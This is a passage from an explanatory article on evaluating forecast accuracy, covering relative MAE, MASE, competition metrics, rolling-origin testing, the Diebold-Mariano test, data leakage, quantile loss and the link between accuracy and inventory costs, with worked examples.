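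Their alternative is the average relative MAE. For each series $i$, divide the method's MAE by the benchmark's MAE over the same test period to get a ratio $r_i$. Then take the geometric mean of the ratios, weighting each by its number of forecasts $n_i$:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right).$$

If a method's MAE is half the benchmark's on one series and twice the benchmark's on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, and it stays 1 if the two methods swap roles. A geometric mean of 0.9 means that the method's MAE is 10% lower than the benchmark's on average. Unlike a MASE above 1, a geometric mean above 1 means that the method did worse than the benchmark, on average, in the test period.

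Davydenko and Fildes tested the measures on 412 monthly product series from a European maker of household and personal care goods. The company's software forecast each product one month ahead, and company staff then changed 69% of the forecasts. The table shows whether the changes helped, with the software's forecast as the benchmark for the average relative MAE.

| Measure | Software's forecast | After staff changes | Forecasts staff raised | Forecasts staff lowered |
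|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% |
| Median percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.71 |

The staff's changes made the forecasts worse according to MAPE but better according to the other three measures. The difference comes mostly from the forecasts they raised. When staff raised a forecast too far, the largest errors tended to come in months with low sales, and MAPE divides by those low sales. Raising a forecast helped most in months with high sales, where MAPE gives the improvement little weight. A company that judged its staff by MAPE might have stopped them from making changes that reduced the average absolute error by about 10%.

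MASE and the average relative MAE differ much less. One shows a slight gain from raising forecasts and the other shows no difference, but both show a large gain from lowering them. On these data, replacing MAPE matters far more than which of the two measures replaces it.

The case for the geometric mean also depends on what the user wants. It suits someone who regards halving an error and doubling it as equal and opposite, while the arithmetic mean suits someone who cares about the amount of error in units of the scale. Suppose the benchmark's MAE is 10 hoses on each of two equally important products, and the method's is 5 on the first and 20 on the second. The ratios of the method's MAE to the benchmark's are then 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which matches the rise in total error from 20 hoses to 25, but their geometric mean is 1, which indicates no change.

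If a method forecasts one series perfectly, its average relative MAE is 0 however badly it does on the others, because a geometric mean is 0 when any of its ratios is 0. This can easily happen with a spare part that sells nothing in the test period and has a forecast of zero. The measure is also unreliable when each series has only a few forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes compare a method with normal errors to one whose errors have the same variance but heavier tails. The two have the same RMSE, and the heavy-tailed method has an MAE about 20% lower. With one forecast per series, however, its average relative MAE is about 31% lower. They found that this distortion becomes negligible with more than four forecasts per series. The measure also favours forecasts of the median, as MAE does, although users can replace MAE with MSE in the ratios.

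Philip Hans Franses's *A note on the MASE* defends MASE on the different ground that scaled absolute errors meet the assumptions of the standard statistical test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. Dividing all of a series' errors by the same number leaves their statistical behaviour unchanged, but dividing each error by a different actual value changes it.

### What competitions and benchmarks use

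The organisers of forecasting competitions have moved away from MAPE. The M3 competition, published in 2000, used sMAPE, its median version and the median relative error. The M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000 series, and its organisers judged point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA), according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* website. The OWA combines sMAPE and MASE by dividing each by the score of a benchmark, the plain naive forecast adjusted for the season:

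$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{benchmark}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{benchmark}}}\right).$$

A value below 1 means the method beat the benchmark on the two measures taken together. Dividing by the benchmark's errors puts sMAPE, a percentage, and MASE, a ratio, on a common scale, but the two measures still have different best forecasts, so an entrant had to compromise between them.

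The M5 competition used a weighted RMSSE, with weights that reflected each series' sales in dollars rather than units. Its data were Walmart sales at 12 levels, from single products in single stores up to the company's total. Most of the 42,840 series were intermittent, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* website, so squared errors were a safer choice than MASE. Squared errors also suit forecasts that must add up from products to stores.

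More recent benchmarks mainly test time-series foundation models. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the measures used by a dozen of these benchmarks. Several also score the whole predictive distribution, often with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

| Competition or benchmark | Year | Measures for point forecasts | Measure for distributions |
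|---|---|---|---|
| M-competition | 1982 | Mainly MAPE | |
| M4 | 2018 | OWA (sMAPE and MASE) | |
| M5 | 2020 | Weighted RMSSE | |
| GIFT-Eval | 2024 | MAPE | CRPS |
| fev-bench | 2025 | MASE | Scaled quantile loss |
| BOOM | 2025 | MASE | CRPS |
| TSFM-Bench | 2025 | MAE, MSE | |
| TS-Arena | 2026 | MASE | |
| LiveHouse-TS | 2026 | RMSE on normalised series, MAPE on some | CRPS |

Of the seven benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 in their list, four use MASE and only LiveHouse-TS uses MAPE, largely because of the data they contain. LiveHouse-TS, for example, scores models on new observations as they arrive, including temperatures and water levels, which can be negative, and earthquake counts, which can be zero for an hour or a day. Wen and colleagues therefore report MAPE only for series whose values stay away from zero.

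One way to combine RMSE across series is to normalise each series first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the units, but a series with a strong trend or seasonal pattern has a large standard deviation, so its errors look small. The airline series from 1949 to 1959 has a standard deviation of about 106 thousand passengers. Dividing by this gives the seasonal naive forecast for 1960 an RMSE of 0.48, which looks good even though the forecast ignored growth. The same forecast has an RMSSE of 1.47, on a scale that already allows for the season.

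Wen and colleagues then rank 12 models on each of ten datasets and average the ranks, so no dataset can dominate the average because its errors are large. But ranking ignores the size of the differences between models, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Hyndman and Koehler left rankings out of their comparison for this reason, and because a method's rank depends on how many other methods are compared.

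Even after this scaling, a model's rank can depend heavily on the error measure. Toto-1.0 had an average rank of 5.05 on MAPE, fifth of the 12, but 10.70 on RMSE, last and behind even the seasonal naive forecast. LiveHouse-TS computes RMSE from each model's mean forecast and MAPE from its median forecast, so the two ranks are based on different forecasts. Toto-1.0's scores were also among the least stable from day to day, which suggests that it makes occasional large errors. Its predictive distributions may also have long tails that pull the mean away from a reasonable median.

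## How much test data does a comparison need?

One test year of a monthly series is usually too little to show which of two similarly accurate methods is better. It gives only twelve errors, and these tend to be similar because all the forecasts start from the same origin. For example, a forecast made in December that underestimates the next year's growth will be too low in most months of that year.

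The airline series shows how strong this tendency is. Suppose a forecaster had used the fixed-growth rule every December from 1950 to 1959 to forecast the next year, adding last year's average gain to each month's value. In four of the ten test years, all twelve errors would have had the same sign. If the signs were independent coin tosses, such a year would occur about once in 2,000 years.

### What the 1960 test can and cannot separate

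In 1960 the fixed-growth rule's MAE was only 0.15 thousand passengers lower than the percentage-growth rule's. Whether that difference is meaningful depends on how much the difference between the two rules' absolute errors varies from month to month. It ranged from 22 thousand in favour of fixed growth in August to 21 thousand in favour of percentage growth in July, with a standard deviation of 10.6 thousand. If the months were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 10.6 divided by √12, or about 3.1 thousand, which is about twenty times the difference in MAE.

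One rule's MAE would have to be about 6.7 thousand lower than the other's, or half of either MAE, for the year of test data to show a difference at the usual 5% level. If the true difference were 0.15 thousand, detecting it would take about 1,600 years of similar monthly data.

Treating the months as independent can also make a result look too certain. The fixed-growth rule beat the seasonal naive forecast by 34.6 thousand in 1960, about five standard errors. In 1958 the seasonal naive forecast was better by 15 thousand, about two standard errors, because traffic hardly grew. Each test mostly reflects growth in its own year, so it gives little evidence of how often such years occur.

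### Testing from several origins

The remedy is to repeat the test from different origins, which forecasters call rolling-origin evaluation or time series cross-validation. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) describes the procedure. The dairy, which has records from January 2019 to December 2025, could apply it as follows.

1. Put the first origin at December 2022, which leaves four years of data for fitting.
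2. Fit each method to the data up to the origin and forecast the next twelve months.
3. Record every error with its origin, its horizon and its calendar month.
4. Move the origin forward one month, add the new month to the data and forecast again.
5. Stop at December 2024, the last origin with twelve months of actual values after it.

This gives 25 origins and 300 errors for each method. Hewamalage and colleagues describe two further choices. The forecaster can refit the method at every origin or, as is common for models that are slow to train, only feed it the new data. The forecaster can also let the fitting data grow or keep its length fixed by dropping the oldest month.

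The 300 errors hold much less information than 300 independent ones, because they concern only 36 different months. Published tests also reuse the same months. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) forecasts the last 18 months of each M4 series one to six months ahead from 13 origins, which gives 78 errors per series on 18 actual values.

Moving the origin a whole year at a time avoids the overlap. The table gives the MAE of the three airline forecasts, in thousands of passengers, for ten test years, each forecast from the previous December.

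| Test year | Seasonal naive | Fixed growth | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 30.5 | 17.5 | **16.2** |
| 1952 | 26.8 | **7.4** | 10.5 |
| 1953 | 28.0 | **11.2** | 12.3 |
| 1954 | 16.8 | **15.8** | 18.1 |
| 1955 | 45.1 | 31.2 | **30.3** |
| 1956 | 44.3 | **7.3** | 9.3 |
| 1957 | 40.2 | **9.8** | 11.0 |
| 1958 | **12.6** | 27.6 | 32.5 |
| 1959 | 47.3 | 34.8 | **34.3** |
| 1960 | 47.8 | **13.3** | 13.4 |
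| Average | 33.9 | **17.6** | 18.8 |

The fixed-growth rule's MAE varies almost fivefold from year to year, and the 1960 test made the rule look more accurate than it usually is. The rule beat percentage growth in seven of the ten years, by 1.2 thousand on average. Testing from several origins can also change how the methods rank. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) reports such a reversal in air pollution forecasts for Elche, Spain.

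### Errors by horizon and by calendar month

A pooled score can hide that a method forecasts well one month ahead but poorly twelve months ahead, or that it fails in the same month every year. Over the ten airline tests, the fixed-growth rule was too low by 3.5 thousand passengers on average. In July it was too low in nine years out of ten, by 15 thousand on average, because summer traffic grew faster than the rest of the year. The percentage-growth rule was too low in July by only 2.4 thousand. Both rules had a July MAE of 17.9 thousand, so the fault shows up only in the signed July errors.

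The effect of the horizon can be separated from that of the month only if the forecast origins fall in different months. If every origin is in December, July is always seven months ahead, and a poor July score could come from the horizon or the month. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) has the same limitation with days of the week. All 48 of its origins are Sundays, so its next-day scores are all for Mondays.

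The dairy's monthly origins would give 25 errors for each horizon and 25 for each calendar month. But the 25 July errors would come from only three Julys, so a single heatwave could still dominate them.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano test is the standard test of whether two sets of forecasts are equally accurate. The user chooses a loss, such as the squared or absolute error, and subtracts one method's loss from the other's in each period $t$ to get a difference $d_t$. The test checks whether the average of these differences, $\bar d$, is further from zero than chance would explain.

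The standard error has to allow for correlation between the differences. A forecast for July made in January and one for August made in February both miss whatever happens in spring, so their errors will be related. The errors of the best possible forecasts $h$ periods ahead are correlated over at most $h-1$ periods, so the usual variance estimate includes that many. With $n$ differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ for their estimated covariance $j$ periods apart,

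$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j .$$

In large samples, values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. In small ones the test declares a difference too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed the usual correction, which multiplies the statistic by

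$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has wider limits than the normal. The table shows how much the multiplier shrinks the statistic.

| Differences available | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
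| 120 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With twelve differences and a horizon of twelve, the multiplier is zero. The variance estimate is also zero, because deviations from their average sum to zero, so the test can't be computed.

The test can also fail at shorter horizons, because its variance estimate can be negative. For the twelve airline differences of 1960, the estimate becomes negative once it includes covariances between differences up to four months apart. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six periods ahead and got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 errors and over 40% of the time with eight. The test's inventors suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes any difference significant. Harvey and colleagues recommend a later test by Coroneo and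 Iacone, in which the variance estimate can't be negative.

The test's result can also depend on how many covariances the user includes. The R package *ForeComp* (2026) shows where the result changes over a range of settings. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that the test can miss a real difference between the methods if the average gap between them changes over time.

The ten airline test years are a simpler case because their forecasts don't overlap. If each year's average difference is treated as a single one-step-ahead observation, the corrected statistic is the ordinary statistic for paired data, the average difference divided by its standard error.

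| Loss | Average difference, fixed minus percentage growth | Standard error | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | −1.23 | 0.61 | −2.0 |
| Squared error | −42.0 | 31.4 | −1.3 |

At the 5% level the limit is 2.26, and the difference between the rules is not significant in either absolute or squared error. At the 10% level the limit is 1.83, and fixed growth is significantly better in absolute error but not in squared error. In squared error, most of fixed growth's lead comes from 1958, when both rules forecast far too high, and that year also adds much of the scatter that makes the lead uncertain.

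The test can also show a clear difference in squared error and none in absolute error, if two methods differ mainly in how often they make very large errors. "Significantly more accurate" therefore means little unless the loss is stated. Estima's version of the test uses squared error by default and offers absolute error as an option. Its manual says the test does not apply when one method is a special case of the other. The seasonal naive forecast is the fixed-growth rule with growth set to zero, so the warning applies to comparing those two methods, but not to comparing the two growth rules.

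### No simple benchmark, or a handicapped one

More test data won't help if the comparison leaves out the most accurate method. Autoformer's developers tested the neural network on daily exchange rates but didn't compare it with the naive forecast, which repeats the latest rate. Hewamalage and colleagues made that comparison and found the naive forecast more accurate at every horizon. Its MAE was 0.192 against Autoformer's 0.279 at 96 days ahead, and 0.694 against 0.963 at 720 days. FiLM's developers had reported that their neural network had a lower MSE than the naive forecast's 0.817 at 720 days, but in five reruns of their published code, FiLM's MSE was between 1.10 and 1.49.

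A benchmark can also be too weak for the data. A third network, Informer, beat a non-seasonal ARIMA model on hourly data with daily and yearly patterns, and its paper won a best-paper award. Hewamalage and her co-authors ran an ARIMA model with seasonal terms on electricity transformer temperatures and got an MSE of 0.140, compared with 0.269 for Informer.

The benchmark also needs to be updated with new data as often as the models it is compared with. On one monthly series in the same article, the plain naive forecast had an RMSE of 37.1 when made from a single origin and 31.2 when updated every month. An exponential smoothing model had an RMSE of 29.9, 19% lower than the single-origin naive forecast but only 4% lower than the updated one.

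Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, treat the naive forecast as the minimum standard for daily forecasts of the S&P 500 share index. They warn that a forecast statistically no different from the naive one can seem to cut the error by 30% to 40% when researchers leave out the naive forecast, smooth the test data and report only the best training run.

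### Choosing after seeing the results

If two methods are equally accurate, each has a 50% chance of winning on a measure fixed in advance. With the garden-hose shop's seasonal pattern, MAE and MAPE pick different winners about 22% of the time. Someone who favours one method and can choose between the two measures after seeing the results can therefore report a win about 61% of the time.

Choosing which test sets or training runs to report can distort a comparison even more. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 46% of the models compared could be made to look best by picking the right four test sets. Sitaula and Opitz avoid choosing among training runs by averaging 30 runs for each of their own models. Running many significance tests creates a similar problem. If a forecaster tests a method against ten equally good rivals at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is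 a 40% chance of finding at least one false difference. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore advise correcting for this when a study compares more than two methods.

The best protection is to write down the error measure, the test period and the statistical test beforehand. Ebrahim and colleagues did this for their simulations before producing any forecasts, and recorded each later change to the plan. One change was to drop the Diebold-Mariano test on real data, because with three forecast origins per series it had almost no chance of finding a difference.

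Changing the error measure late in a study can be legitimate if readers are told. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found that MASE hardly depended on the model on their daily rainfall data. About 73% of days were dry, and one model's MASE was 0.6398, exactly the same as forecasting zero every day. They switched to the models' own training loss and listed the switch among their limitations.

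### Test data the method has already seen

Preparing the data can leak information about the test period to a forecasting method. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a series that moves at random, so no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. They separated the series into fast and slow components and forecast each one. When they separated the whole series at once, including the test period, the RMSE was 3.12, against 3.46 for the naive forecast. When they separated only the data available at each forecast origin, it was 5.65. Scaling or smoothing a series before dividing it into training and test periods carries the same risk.

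With foundation models, test data may have leaked into the training data before the user receives the model. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment from the benchmark *GIFT-Eval* (2024), which compared two versions of the Moirai model. The original had been trained on 0.1% of the benchmark's test data, and the new version on none of it. On the affected data, the original's MAPE was lower by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium and 29 at long. The gap was 4 points for the small model and 34 for the large one.

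There are reasons to doubt these figures. The two versions were trained on different collections throughout, so the leak may not explain the whole gap. Two of the twelve long-horizon comparisons account for over half of the 29-point average gap, which falls to 16 points without them. The results for two traffic datasets are also identical in every digit, one horizon apart, which suggests a copying error.

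Leaks can also come from related series. Meyer and his co-authors trained a small network on seven national share indices and tested it on the American S&P 500 during the 2020 crash. Up to the start of May, its MAE was about 190 when the training data covered 2020 and 217 when the data stopped in 2019. After that, the two versions were about equally accurate.

Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They compared rain gauges whose records are in the Chronos models' training files with nearby gauges that are not in those files. The models forecast the gauges in the training files slightly worse, and after adjusting for how hard each gauge is to forecast, any hidden advantage was at most 5% to 6% of the loss. This is likely because each day of these records appeared only about once in training. When the researchers added exact copies of series to further training, most models needed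 between 8 and 80 exposures to a series before they forecast it noticeably better. Yang and colleagues don't generalise beyond rainfall and Chronos.

Since outsiders can rarely check what data a model was trained on, Meyer and his co-authors propose testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. However, newer data can be easier or harder to forecast than older data. In the rainfall study, the newest records were easier to forecast than older records from the same group of gauges, and the difference was about twice the size of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. A method's score on new data should therefore be compared with other methods' scores on the same months, rather than with its own score on older data.

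## Which measure suits which purpose?

The best measure is the one whose penalty grows with the size of an error in the same way as the harm the error causes. MAE fits when the harm is proportional to the error. RMSE fits when the harm grows faster than the error, or when forecasts must add up to a total. MAPE is defensible when a given percentage error matters equally at every level and actual values stay far from zero. If forecasting too low is worse than forecasting too high, or the reverse, none of the three fits and a quantile forecast is appropriate.

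### The cost of a shortage

The garden-hose forecasts A, B and C are too low in every month, so each error is a shortage. Suppose the shop's costs follow one of these rules:

- It buys every missing hose from a rival at £5 above the usual price.
- It has a reserve of 10 hoses, which it refills each month, and pays the extra £5 only beyond that.
- Its supplier fines it £2 for each percentage point by which a month's sales differ from the forecast.

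| Cost rule | A (10 every month) | B (60 in July, 4 otherwise) | C (10% every month) | Measure with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 per missing hose | £600 | **£520** | £550 | MAE |
| £5 per hose beyond a reserve of 10 | **£0** | £250 | £150 | RMSE |
| £2 per percentage point | £516 | £262 | **£240** | MAPE |

The costs rank the forecasts as RMSE does because the reserve makes large shortages disproportionately expensive. With only 4 hoses in reserve, however, the costs would be £360, £280 and £340, which would rank the forecasts as MAE does. A forecaster who knows the cost rule should therefore calculate the cost directly rather than use an error measure as a substitute.

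RMSE exactly matches costs that grow with the square of the error. A power company comes close to this if it covers a shortfall by starting increasingly expensive plants, so that each extra megawatt costs a fixed amount more than the last. Costs that depend only on the percentage error, like the supplier's fine, are rarer, because a 10% error usually costs more on 200 hoses than on 20. MAPE is easier to justify when readers will judge the forecasts in percentages, as they do with growth rates.

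### When too little costs more than too much

If actual sales are 100, RMSE, MAE and MAPE all give forecasts of 90 and 110 the same score. The two errors are rarely equally bad for a dairy deciding how much ice cream to make for July. For example, if each litre it is short loses 90p of profit and each unsold litre costs 30p, making too little costs three times as much as making too much by the same amount.

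If the dairy makes one more litre, it gains 90p when sales turn out higher than its output and loses 30p when they don't. Extra litres stop paying when the two expected amounts are equal, which happens at the output $x$ where

$$P(Y \le x) = \frac{90}{90+30} = 0.75.$$

That output is the 75% quantile of sales, and a forecast of it is a quantile forecast. If July's sales are lognormal with a median of 100 thousand litres and $\sigma = 0.3$, the costs are as follows.

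| Output (thousand litres) | Best forecast under | Chance of running short | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.4 | MAPE | 62% | £19,400 |
| 100 | MAE | 50% | £16,200 |
| 104.6 | RMSE | 44% | £15,000 |
| 122.4 | 75% quantile score | 25% | **£13,100** |

The quantile score, also called the pinball loss, weights the two kinds of miss differently. For a quantile of level $\tau$, a forecast $x$ and an actual value $y$, it is

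$$L_\tau(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x,\\ (1-\tau)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x. \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.75$, a litre short scores 0.75 and a litre too many scores 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as their costs of 90p and 30p. Multiplying the score by £1.20 gives the dairy's cost. With $\tau = 0.5$, the score is half the absolute error, so MAE is the special case in which a litre short and a litre too many cost the same.

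If an unsold litre cost three times as much as a litre short, the best output would be the 25% quantile, 81.7 thousand litres. MAPE also favours low forecasts, but how low depends on the uncertainty of sales, not on the costs. For this July, the best forecast under MAPE would be the best output if an unsold litre cost 1.6 times as much as a litre short. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that ratio would be 2.2.

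In *Against your better judgment?*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) recommend that companies separate forecasts from decisions. In their example, a company expects to sell 106 units next week but stocks 116, because running out costs more than overstocking. Of the forecasters they surveyed, 62.7% adjusted the forecast itself to allow for such costs. Scoring those forecasts by RMSE counts a deliberate safety margin as an error. A forecaster can avoid this by producing a predictive distribution, from which the company can take a mean for its budget and a quantile for its orders.

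### Four monthly cases

| Case | Measure | Reason | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline traffic for capacity planning | RMSE, plus a quantile score if full aircraft cost more than empty seats | Large shortfalls are hard to cover, and monthly forecasts must add up to the year | One odd month can decide the ranking |
| Product with near-zero winter sales | MAE if every missing unit costs the same, RMSE if large summer shortages cost more | Both count errors in units, so quiet months don't dominate | Poor winter forecasts hardly affect the score |
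| Spare part with many zero months | RMSE for the forecast, a quantile score or stock simulation for the order | A forecast of zero can't win merely because most months are zero | One rare large order can dominate a short test |
| Range of products of different sizes | MASE or RMSSE, weighted by each product's value | Scaling removes the units, and the weights reflect what matters to the company | Products with very small scales can dominate the average |

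For the airline, the fixed-growth and percentage-growth forecasts of 1960 had practically the same RMSE. If a passenger without a seat costs the airline three times as much as an empty seat, the quantile score at 75% is a better measure, because it weights the two errors in that ratio. Its average is 6.8 thousand for fixed growth and 5.4 thousand for percentage growth, where lower is better. Fixed growth fell short by a total of 83 thousand passengers in the months when it was too low, against 48 thousand for percentage growth. Percentage growth does better partly because its forecast is higher on average, and the planner could gain much of the same advantage by adding a safety margin to the fixed-growth forecast.

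When a product has near-zero winter sales, forecasters need a percentage error more often for reports than for choosing a method. They can report WAPE, the total absolute error as a share of total sales, which ranks methods in the same order as MAE.

Even a perfect forecast of average sales isn't enough to decide how many of a spare part to stock. If a part sells 0.6 units a month on average, with Poisson sales, the best forecast under MAE is zero units a month. If a replacement takes three months to arrive, the shop can expect to sell 1.8 units while it waits, but it needs 4 in stock to have at least a 95% chance of meeting all demand in that time.

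Averaging errors across a range of products requires choosing how much weight each product gets. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (2025), which describes a planning system for a large manufacturer, weights MAPE by revenue, so a modest error on a high-revenue product can count for more than a large error on a low-revenue one. It also reports the share of products with errors below 10%, from 10% to 20%, from 20% to 40% and above 40%, which shows whether a poor average comes from a few products or most of them. Revenue weights work equally well with MASE.

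### A procedure

1. **Fix the measure before forecasting.** The forecaster writes down the decision, what each kind of miss costs and which measure follows from that. Gneiting says that asking for "some" forecast and scoring it by "some" measure is "not a meaningful endeavor".
2. **Fit with a matching loss.** The rule for RMSE and MAE carries over, so a method that will face a quantile score should minimise that score. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, go a step further and choose a model's parameters by a cost function that balances unmet demand against excess stock.
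3. **Include the seasonal naive forecast.** Fildes and Goodwin studied four companies closely and found that one company's software forecast worse than simply repeating the latest value. Its forecasters didn't know.
4. **Report bias beside accuracy.** For hose forecasts A, B and C, the bias equals the MAE, which reveals that every error was a shortage. Adding 10 hoses to every forecast would make A perfect.
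5. **Look at the errors by month.** The airline's fixed-growth rule, for example, was too low in nine Julys out of ten. Horizons need the same check, and *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice* lists averaging over them among the key mistakes companies make.

### One measure or several?

Forecasters disagree about whether to report more than one measure. Fildes and Goodwin recommend several because no single one gives a complete picture. The textbook chapter *Error measures* also suggests looking at more than one, but warns that different measures favour different forecasts. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, compares the major measures and finds none superior to all the others. It prefers sMAPE and MSE for reporting the results of a particular method.

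The objection to reporting several measures is that they often disagree, and whoever writes the comparison can then stress the convenient one. When staff adjustments improve the median percentage error but worsen the MAPE, as Davydenko and Fildes describe, a manager can quote the median to justify keeping the adjustments or the MAPE to justify stopping them. INSEAD's preferred pair, sMAPE and MSE, has the same problem because the two measures have different best forecasts.

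Extra error measures help diagnose a forecast's faults, since bias, monthly errors and the ratio of RMSE to MAE each reveal a different one. They do harm when a company uses several of them to choose between forecasts. A company can avoid this by naming one deciding measure in advance and publishing the others alongside it.

### What companies use

Surveys seem to show that percentage errors became the standard in business between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. The table gives the share of practitioners who named each type of measure. Gneiting collected the figures for the first three surveys, and the 2007 figures come from Fildes and Goodwin.

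| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 32% | 44% |

Some of the rise from 9% may come from a change in the survey question. Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, asked people at a conference in Quebec to write down the criteria that forecasters *should* use. Of the 75 practitioners who replied, 20 listed MSE, 14 MAE and 7 MAPE, while another 14 mentioned accuracy without naming a measure. The later surveys asked which measures forecasters actually used.

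Fildes and Goodwin's 120 respondents came mostly from four practitioner conferences in the United States. Only 27.5% used more than one error measure, and 25% named none. In two of the companies they studied, the software divided each error by the forecast instead of the actual value. If actual sales are 100, a forecast of 50 then has an error of 100% and a forecast of 150 has an error of 33%, so staff can improve their scores by forecasting high.

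Newer evidence is more limited but consistent with this. In a survey of supply-chain planners from around 2012, 52% used WAPE. Gilliland (2012), in *More on forecasting benchmarks*, doubts the industry average errors that such surveys report, such as 39% for consumer goods, because companies may calculate them differently. For example, the MAPE of hose forecast A is about twice its WAPE.

Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, asked 200 manufacturers for their MAPE. For single products one month ahead, the average answer was 40% and the median 31%. Some respondents had apparently given their accuracy instead of their error, for example 85% for a 15% error. In *Best MAPE formula to use for forecasting* (2018), the Institute of Business Forecasting, a trade body, reported from its own survey data that most companies used MAPE. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management*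 (2025) still calls MAPE very popular in practice.

### Better scores and better decisions

A more accurate forecast does not always change a decision. If hoses come in boxes of 24, July forecasts of 195 and 210 both mean ordering nine boxes. A more accurate forecast can also lead to a worse decision, as a large test on spare parts shows.

Chin, Cheng and Gunawan compared 38 forecasting methods in *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), using parts that a logistics company supplies under contract. About 70% of the monthly values were zero. They fed every method's forecasts into the same stock rule and replayed 20,330 real orders, counting an order as filled only if every part in it was available. The table shows six of the methods. The error score averages absolute errors, each relative to the error of a recent three-month average, and stock is relative to that of the plain naive forecast.

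| Method | Error score | Orders filled | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | **0.80** | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small (foundation model) | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM (foundation model) | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Plain naive | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Croston's method | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | **91%** | 1.49 |

Croston's method forecasts the size of sales and the gaps between them separately, and ADIDA forecasts totals over longer periods. Both tend to overforecast these parts, which raises the error in months without sales but leaves more stock on the shelf. Across all 38 methods, the rankings by accuracy and by orders filled had a correlation of −0.56.

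The methods that filled more orders also held more stock, which explains part of their success. When Chin and colleagues chose the cheapest safety margin for each method, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer significant. The error score also uses absolute errors, which favour low forecasts when demand is zero in most months. The result may therefore reflect how MAE behaves on intermittent series more than accuracy in general. Chin and colleagues did not rank the methods by squared error.

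Chin and colleagues isolated the effect of forecasting low by multiplying all of TimesFM's forecasts for 500 parts by a constant. Cutting the forecasts by a quarter improved the error score from 0.95 to 0.86, but stock then met demand in full in 59% of months with sales, down from 64%. Raising the original forecasts by 39%, which roughly removed the bias, increased that share to 68% but required 76% more stock.

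On Walmart's retail sales from the M5 competition, which have fewer zeros than the spare-parts data, forecasts that ranked higher on accuracy also tended to rank higher on service. The correlation between the two rankings was +0.36, compared with −0.58 for the spare parts on the same measure of service.

A low RMSE doesn't guarantee low inventory costs either. Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, simulated demand for truck parts in 48 scenarios and calculated the yearly cost of stock, orders and shortages under seven forecasting methods. Random forest, a machine-learning method, had the lowest RMSE, 0.59. Croston's method had an RMSE of 0.67 but was about 1% cheaper, a gap too small to matter much. The difference was larger for XGBoost, another machine-learning method, which had the same MAE as random forest and almost the same RMSE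 but cost 9% more. Within single scenarios, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE, so neither measure helped identify the cheapest method.

The link is much closer on ordinary monthly data. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, ran 11 methods on 334 monthly industry series and simulated a warehouse that reorders every month. MAPA, which combines forecasts made from monthly, quarterly and longer totals, had the lowest sMAPE and was among the best at keeping stock costs down. The plain naive forecast and two trend methods did badly on both. When deliveries take twelve months, the warehouse has to cover total demand over those months, and the rankings by sMAPE and by the variance of the error in that total have a correlation of 0.88. The main exception is automatic ARIMA, which ranked seventh on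 sMAPE but third on the variance of the error in the total.

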